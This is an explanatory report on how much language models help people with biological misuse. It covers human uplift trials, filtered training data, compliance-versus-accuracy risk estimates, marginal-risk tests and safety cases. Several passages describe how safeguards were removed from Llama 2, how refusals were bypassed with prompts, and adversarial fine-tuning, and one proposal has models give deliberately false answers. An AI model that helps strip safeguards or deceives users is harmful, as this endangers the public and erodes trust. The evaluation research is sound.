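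### Wrong advice in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues concluded from the chat records that participants got usable step-by-step instructions from the models for cell culture but struggled with molecular cloning, which required assembling pieces of DNA. For cloning, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models made their first request for cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Measuring only the time to the first request would therefore have suggested an uplift that did not appear in the rate of correct requests.

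*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and the policy research organisation RAND, examines this task more closely. It concentrates on choosing the DNA fragments, which a person can do entirely at a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to complete the task, so poor laboratory skills appeared to be the main obstacle.

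But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. The participants' notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right fragments with the wrong method. That left only 29 people who could have succeeded. In the formula above, the part in square brackets was therefore 29/60, or 48%, and *h* was 12/29, or 41%, whereas the original coding implied 93% and 21%. Both pairs multiply to 20%, but the notebooks attribute more of the failures to the part in square brackets and fewer to *h*.

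The 41% may be too high for the group as a whole, because people who chose the right fragments may also have been better at laboratory work. These counts also don't show that the models caused every wrong choice, since people can choose wrongly without a model. However, the internet group completed the task slightly more often.

However, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Repeating the trial with these models might therefore show more uplift, even if the participants were no more skilled.

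The models' errors at this step were mostly failures to analyse DNA sequences that the participants already had. A filtered model's errors would more often come from missing facts. The two kinds of error probably look alike to a novice, because both lead to a specific recommendation with an explanation.

### Written tests of novices

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. The study, led by SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each,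 either with models or with only the internet. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, because they describe the interval as one for an odds ratio and the figure is closer to the ratio of the odds, (17/83)/(5/95) or about 3.9, than to the ratio of the percentages, about 3.4. The improvement is large on either measure, though novices with models still failed about five times in six.

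On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. On a test about working with human pathogens, they scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on most of the tests.

Models working alone often did better than the people using them, so a model's benchmark score can overstate what its users achieve. On a molecular biology test, models scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with models. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. If the novices on the molecular biology test saw the models' answers and never corrected a wrong one, they must have rejected about half of the right ones. The novices may instead have asked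 poorer questions or used weaker models, so these scores are not enough to calculate *r*.

The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of very difficult questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. But the researchers stopped using this test early because a few participants had found questions from it posted in full online.

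In one task, access to models made no clear difference. The researchers gave every participant the scientific paper on which a long virology problem was based. Participants without models scored 58.2%, and those with models scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues think this was because participants with the paper had to read rather than search for information. If so, a model adds little once a person has the right text. O'Brien and colleagues had assumed something similar about models with search tools, before O'Brien changed his mind. But this was only one task with about 15 participants, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

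### Whether people noticed the errors

Neither study directly measured how often people recognised the wrong answers they received. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to spot incorrect or incomplete responses, judge their quality or think of useful follow-up questions. They offer this as an explanation for the difference between benchmark and laboratory results, but did not test it.

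The notebooks offer some indirect evidence. Participants could send their assembled DNA for sequencing and get the results within a day, so they could discover a mistake that the model had missed. But 27 people were still using a wrong combination of fragments in their last attempt. Some may never have reached sequencing, but many seem not to have found the error in eight weeks.

People may find it easier to sense that a model is unreliable than to identify which of its answers are wrong. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group, who had not used models for this work, became more convinced that models would have helped.

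In the written study, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to search the participants' notes for particular behaviours. It found attempts to verify a model's output in 83% of cases, and doubts about which of several models to believe in 52%. (These percentages fit a total of 77, but the study had only 57 participants, so some people were probably counted more than once.) One participant noticed that two models contradicted each other and looked for outside sources to settle the question. Corrections were less common. According to the notes, participants fixed a major error in 17% of cases with models and 10% without. After statistical adjustment, the estimated increase was 37 percentage points, but the interval ran from 6 to 67, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

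Participants' confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When people with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models. But models also made people feel sure more often, and people with models most often reported confidence between 90 and 100. This can increase the number of confident errors even when each confident answer is more likely to be right. In a hypothetical case where people with models were certain about 40% of their answers and people without them about 15%, 22% of all answers in the first group would be confidently wrong, compared with about 10% in the second.

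Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which is expected when the model usually knows more than the person. With a filtered model, the same habit could lower a novice's score on the subject removed from its training data. Comparing its answers with those of the other models could reveal what it had invented. Asking the same model again might also help, since DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday each time in the example from Kalai and colleagues.

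Zhang and colleagues also state that plausible but wrong answers often hinder misuse better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused looks elsewhere, while one who gets a wrong answer wastes effort following it. If that is right, a filtered model that confabulates might obstruct a novice more than one that admits ignorance. But they give no figures for the claim and did not assign anyone to a model that gave deliberately misleading answers.

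### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

The models in the two studies came from the same generation. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that had a co-author on the laboratory trial. The group with models could use o3 throughout that trial but did not do significantly better than the group without them.

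One likely reason is that a written test supplies the question. An expert has already decided what matters and put it in technical language, so the participant can paste it into a model. In the written study, about 80% of cases showed signs that people had asked a model directly for the answer. In the laboratory, participants had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong with their cells before they could ask about it. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image, and heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture.

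The internet group also had more time to catch up in the laboratory. In eight weeks, participants could watch many demonstrations and try again, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A lead that is large after 90 minutes could shrink in that time. Laboratory participants also had to complete a chain of steps, so help with one step did little good if another failed.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from experience rather than from text. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that policymakers should not rely on it to prevent misuse, which may require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge.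 Many people with models failed at choosing DNA fragments, which takes no manual skill. However, far fewer participants succeeded at virus production, so some practical difficulty remained.

### Trials with trained biologists

AI companies run their own trials before releasing models. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic found notable uplift in trials of novices planning to acquire biological weapons, and that this contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They add that some earlier uplift studies used only eight to ten people.

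The strongest developer result from 2026 comes from a trial with 33 participants that Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctoral-level training averaged 0.64 out of 1 on a demanding planning task with the model, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders judged no plan fully workable. This trial also tested written work, so it does not show what the biologists could have done in a laboratory.

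In a 2024 OpenAI trial, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 among 50 experts and by 0.25 among 50 students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Experts may get more from a model because they ask better questions and discard more of its mistakes. If so, they would also lose less when filtering the training data makes a model less reliable.

People trained in biology may still miss a model's mistakes, particularly outside their own field. In a small 2025 study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, graduate-trained biologists made predictions about an unfamiliar subject. Those with models did slightly worse than those without, and invented information misled some of them. The difference was not significant, but it illustrates that the *c* in the formula depends on a person's knowledge of the particular subject rather than their qualifications.

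### The "uncensored" Llama 2

The best-known human study of a model with its safeguards removed is a 2023 hackathon in which Gopal and colleagues used two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Participants pretended to be planning an attack with the 1918 influenza virus and said so openly in their prompts. The standard version usually refused, but the "Spicy" version, which the researchers had altered to remove its safeguards, gave some participants nearly all the key information that the researchers thought necessary.

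Critics objected that the study could not measure uplift because it had no group with only a search engine. The paper acknowledged that the information was already public. When participants missed something important, the researchers also questioned the model themselves to see whether it could provide it, which tests what the model can tell somebody who knows what to ask. The paper reported that invented facts and citations wasted much of the participants' time. It said that the model could guide a user quickly "if that user can recognize and ignore inaccurate responses", which assumes a *c* close to 100%. One critic replied that such a user would already need to be an expert.

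The authors agreed that a controlled study would be useful and said they were unsure whether Llama 2 helped more than a search engine. They were mainly concerned about future models, which they expected to hallucinate less, and they revised the paper to make that clearer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models avoid several old mistakes, which partly supports the authors' expectation. This finding is less informative about filtered models, which may lack facts that better reasoning cannot supply.

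Another objection was that the researchers had trained the Spicy version on virology texts as well as removing its refusals. The researchers replied that, to their surprise, it did not give noticeably more information than the standard version did once they had used prompts to get past its refusals. Most of the information presumably came from Llama 2's original training.

### What carries over to filtered models

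None of these trials used a model known to have been both trained on filtered data and stripped of its safeguards. The Spicy model meets only the second condition. Some models in the laboratory trial may have been trained on filtered data, since OpenAI had built its hazard filter for GPT-4o, but participants switched freely between models and no group had an unfiltered version for comparison. Any estimate of how much a filtered model without safeguards would help someone must therefore be inferred from trials of other models.

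The existing trials probably overstate how much a filtered model would help with the facts its filter removed. Participants used models with extensive knowledge of biology, and novices still acted on wrong advice. A model without those facts would presumably give more wrong advice, and nothing in the trials suggests that novices would notice. They could even do worse with such a model than with the internet alone if they spent weeks on an invented detail that a search would have corrected.

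For subjects that were not filtered out of the training data, the trials may understate how much a model helps. The laboratory tasks were ordinary molecular biology, so a filtered model should be about as useful for them as an unfiltered one. The leading open-weight models have probably overtaken the models tested in both February studies. The participants in those studies were also novices, who are least able to correct a model's errors. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

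## What the distinction does to misuse risk estimates for open weights

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft of voluntary guidelines for developers, defines misuse risk as the probability of a harm combined with its size. The institute points out that harm to the public often takes a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. An evaluator can't work out the probability that the chain succeeds just from how often a safeguard-stripped model answers, because it also depends on how often the answers are correct and whether a person could act on them.

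### From answered requests to a finished task

Suppose a task has ten steps, and one mistake ruins the result. A person asks a model about each step and follows every answer exactly. A model that has learned the subject gives correct advice 90% of the time, while one trained on filtered data is correct 60% of the time. Both answer every request, so both score 100% on a compliance test.

If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, for the first model and 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, for the second. The second model is two-thirds as accurate on each step, but the person is about 58 times less likely to finish the task with its help.

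These figures are not a forecast for any real task, partly because real errors are not independent. A model that gets the starting point wrong may get every later step wrong too. At the second model's 60% accuracy per step, the person would succeed 60% of the time if each set of ten answers were either entirely right or entirely wrong, but would never succeed if every set contained exactly four mistakes.

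People also notice some errors. The table uses the invented correction rates from the previous section, where a novice corrects one error in ten and an expert corrects seven in ten. It assumes that nobody rejects good advice or carries it out badly.

| Model's accuracy per step | Nobody corrects errors | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 39% | 74% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 28% |

The less accurate model cuts the novice's chance of success by a factor of about 34 and the expert's by a factor of less than three. A single risk figure for a filtered model would therefore be misleading without a description of the user.

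Some steps also matter more than others, and filtering doesn't affect them all equally. Suppose filtering lowers accuracy to 20% on two steps that depend on removed facts and leaves it at 90% on the other eight. Using the average accuracy of 76% for every step would give a 6.4% chance of completing all ten (0.76¹⁰). The actual chance, if nobody corrects errors, is 0.9⁸ × 0.2², or 1.7%. But if the person finds the two missing facts in a published paper, it rises to 0.9⁸, or 43%.

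A person can also try again. Twenty independent attempts with a 0.6% chance each would give an 11% chance of at least one success, though someone who keeps asking the same model may keep getting the same mistake.

### Counting every answer as capability

An evaluator who checks only compliance, treating every answer as capability, would rate the 60% model as highly as the 90% one. This overstates the risk of the filtered model and weakens the incentive to filter, because filtering takes effort and may remove some useful knowledge, yet it would not lower the model's estimated risk.

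Exaggerated estimates can also discredit later warnings. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes an early study in which small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents "widely accessible", but their study had no comparison group that used only the internet. Two larger studies included such a group, one with 45 participants and OpenAI's with 100, and neither found a statistically significant uplift. People who remember both the first claim and the later results may distrust the next warning, even if its evidence is much better.

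Peppin and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that the evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biorisk, and that such harms were a future risk rather than an immediate threat. Their reading of the studies is a little too confident. Small trials without a significant result can't rule out a useful effect. A table in the review lists Anthropic's test of Claude 3 as showing "minor uplift" of unclear significance, but the table's caption includes it among the non-significant results. The review also predates the 2026 trials, one of which found that novices did much better on written biology problems with models than without.

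Their recommendations hold up better. Peppin and colleagues want researchers to analyse the whole chain from malicious intent to a release, including materials, laboratory skills and equipment, instead of testing only what a model knows about biology. The ten-step illustration is a crude version of this analysis. They also ask for more precise threat models and for experiments with clear controls. They write that dismissing AI's potential to add to biorisk "would be irresponsible", and they do not treat the lack of evidence as reassurance.

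### Treating wrong answers as proof of safety

An evaluator can make the opposite mistake of concluding from a set of wrong answers that the model is harmless. Those answers come from only one version of the model and one set of questions. The knowledge may still be in the weights, as it was in most of the unlearned models that researchers retrained. Removing the safeguards may also have made the model's answers worse, in which case a less damaging method would reveal more.

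The user may also supply the missing information. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. A model that has to find the text may do worse. Human experts search the web more effectively in their own field than non-experts do, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that the same may be true of language models, though it reports no known direct test in large ones. If so, filtering would still make a model with a browser less accurate, but by less than its closed-book score suggests.

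Later training can also restore some or all of the knowledge, at little computing cost if someone has suitable data.

In the illustration, an evaluator who reported a 1.7% chance of success would be right only about a person who relied entirely on the model. For someone who had found the right paper, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 25.

Overestimates of misuse risk are easier to correct than underestimates. A developer who holds back a model because the estimate was too high can test it again and release it later, although researchers and businesses lose the use of it in the meantime. Once the weights are released, the developer can't withdraw them, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, even if the estimate turns out to have been too low.

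### Harm from false answers

False answers can themselves cause harm, and an estimate that counts only successful misuse leaves that harm out. In the best case, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, a would-be attacker wastes effort on a procedure that can't work.

However, wrong instructions for handling dangerous materials could also cause a fire, a poisoning or an infection. These could harm neighbours and emergency workers as well as the person following the instructions. A confidently worded fabrication might encourage someone to attempt a task they would have abandoned if the model had answered "I don't know". The human trials used harmless materials or written tasks, so they provide no estimate of how often such accidents would happen.

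People with legitimate questions face a similar danger. A laboratory technician might ask a filtered model how to disinfect a bench after a spill and get an invented answer, because the filter removed the correct one from the training data along with more hazardous text. If the model answered "I don't know" instead, the technician would check a safety manual.

The same concern applies to proposals to teach models false beliefs about hazardous procedures. *Open Technical Problems* presents this as a possible addition to refusal training and unlearning, but lists difficulties including unreliable generalisation and unintended effects on related beliefs. When O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar, it did not work. Even if the method worked, the developer would have to make sure the false procedure failed safely, which might require as much expertise as the real one.

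The main part of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft covers deliberate misuse and excludes accidental harm, but its appendix on chemistry and biology suggests that organisations consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise or oversight. An evaluation that covered both kinds of harm would record a dangerous false answer as a safety problem but not as evidence of weapons knowledge.

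### How far to rely on filtering

EleutherAI claims that a model without dangerous knowledge is unlikely to help with misuse, even if it doesn't refuse requests. This is reasonable when the user relies entirely on the model for that knowledge. In the group's blog post, O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other defences.

Kyle O'Brien has since warned that filtering alone is not enough, because users can retrain an open-weight model or give it the missing text. O'Brien now expects AI agents to help even people who already have the information, so a filtered model's ability to use supplied text looks like a more serious weakness than it did in 2025.

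Researchers also disagree about how precise a filter can be. A narrow filter may leave enough general science for a capable model to work out what is missing, while a broad one may make the model much less useful to scientists. Anthropic's experiment somewhat supported the worry about broad filters.

O'Brien and colleagues are more optimistic about the trade-off. They were surprised that deleting roughly a tenth of the training data harmed their models' general abilities so little, and they came to think removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. But they measured those abilities mostly with exam questions and tests of everyday reasoning, which could miss a loss that a working virologist would notice.

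*Open Technical Problems* suggests, from mixed results, that filtering gives more durable protection when it covers an entire scientific or engineering field than when it covers a niche topic. This would make sense if a model can fill a small gap using related knowledge. The paper also cites gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective. The comparison with o4-mini does not establish this, because OpenAI may have used the same hazard filter for both models.

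A company that hosts its own model can avoid some of this trade-off. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could train the model on filtered data and let only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive material. The developer of an open-weight model could restrict access to its own database, but couldn't stop users from connecting the model to a different database.

### Marginal risk as a test for release

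Developers can also judge a release by its marginal risk. Thinking Machines Lab did this for Inkling, asking whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company says that finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customisation or ability to handle several kinds of media would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

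The comparison is informative only if evaluators count correct and usable answers. Stripped models that comply with nearly every request are already available, so a new model can hardly exceed them on compliance. By that measure, even a much more knowledgeable model would add no risk. If evaluators instead measured the chance of finishing the task in the illustration, they would find that it rises from 0.6% with the 60% model to 35% with the 90% model.

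Filtering a new model keeps it from adding marginal risk on the removed subject, but doesn't reduce the risk that already exists. If an equally capable unfiltered model is already public, an attacker can use that one instead.

A more general weakness is that a series of small additions can each pass the test. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than two percentage points over the best model already public. Each approved release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten releases that each add two points would all pass and together raise the chance by 20 points.

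That baseline can move quickly. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber capability between the leading open and closed models at four to seven months. A model that would fail a marginal-risk test today might therefore pass unchanged within months because a competitor has released a similar one.

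Governments or groups of developers could deal with this by measuring every release against the models available on a fixed date, or by limiting the total increase in risk. A single developer has less reason to do either, because withholding a model prevents little misuse if an equivalent is already public. Each release could therefore be reasonable on its own even though the combined increase in risk is more than anyone would have approved at the start.

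Applying the test also requires evidence that was scarce until recently. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reviewed the marginal risks and benefits of open-weight models and found too little evidence to settle whether restrictions were warranted (quoted in TechFreedom, 2024).

### Arguing that a model cannot help

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It may include an inability argument, which holds that the model could not provide dangerous help even without safeguards. Inability arguments suit open-weight models better than arguments that depend on refusals, because users can remove the refusals.

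The developer first has to specify the harm, who might attempt it and what tasks they would have to complete. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls this a threat profile. The argument then needs at least one essential task that the model can't help with and that the attacker can't complete in another way. The institute suggests that weak performance on one subtask can be a strong sign that a model will fail at the whole task. That is convincing for a model working alone, but if a person could do the subtask with a search engine, the model's failure would not prevent the harm.

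The developer also has to show that the model fails because it lacks the ability. If a model scores zero because it refuses to answer, as gpt-oss did on OpenAI's long biology questions, the score is not evidence of inability. A useful test would remove the refusals, grade the answers for correctness and try to recover any hidden knowledge. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends using prompts, software tools and fine-tuning to get the best performance out of the model. If attackers could put more effort or resources into this than the evaluators did, the institute wants evaluators to allow for the difference.

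A model that fails every test may still succeed occasionally. If experts grade 100 independent answers and find none workable, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, they would have to grade about 3,000 answers without finding a workable one. Few organisations could get that much expert time. The institute also describes a quicker option, which is to test the model on a task that experts believe is much easier than the harmful one. If the model fails the easier task, it will probably fail the harder one too.

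A safety argument for an open-weight model also has to remain true after release. A developer can withdraw a hosted model if someone discovers a better way to misuse it, but copies of an open-weight model remain available while tools improve, other people publish retrained versions and newer models become able to supply the missing facts. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests a margin of safety to allow for what attackers learn after release, and a larger margin when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate less certain.

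Filtering can support a limited inability argument. A developer might show that a novice will get little correct help on the removed subject from the released model alone, without retraining it or supplying the missing texts. *Deep Ignorance* provides fairly good evidence that filtered small models lack the relevant knowledge. To argue that the weights could never help anyone, the developer would also have to show that they wouldn't help experts, or people who retrain the model or give it outside documents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* states that no current method can offer hard guarantees of safety.

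### Official guidance from 2025 and 2026

American and British guidance recommends that developers provide some of this evidence but does not require it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft lists training-data filtering as one possible way to reduce misuse risk. It recommends that developers publish their filtering criteria when possible and consider testing a model both with and without its safeguards. It gives the example of an expert grading whether a model's instructions are precise and accurate enough to be useful to a malicious actor. The draft also allows grading by an AI system with a rubric, but warns that this can introduce further error.

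Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute consider training-data curation and full-access audits two of the most important techniques for managing the risk from open-weight models. A full-access audit lets evaluators modify the model as well as question it. The institute calls worst-case tests of a model after adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases".

Few developers have reported taking that step. In March 2026, *Open Technical Problems* identified gpt-oss as the only known frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Thinking Machines Lab has since described a fine-tuning study meant to bring out Inkling's worst-case capabilities.

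British and American government evaluators have also published a test that separates willingness from ability, though it tested hacking and the model was not known to have been trained on filtered data. Kimi K3 was willing to attempt exploits, which is all a compliance test would have recorded, but according to TechInformed it never managed to run code of its own choosing on 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20 of them.

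US guidance is still developing. In a 2026 draft, NIST, the US standards agency, covers automated benchmarks but acknowledges that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. On 24 November 2026, it announced another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), on measuring uplift itself. NIST is accepting comments on that draft until 22 February 2027.
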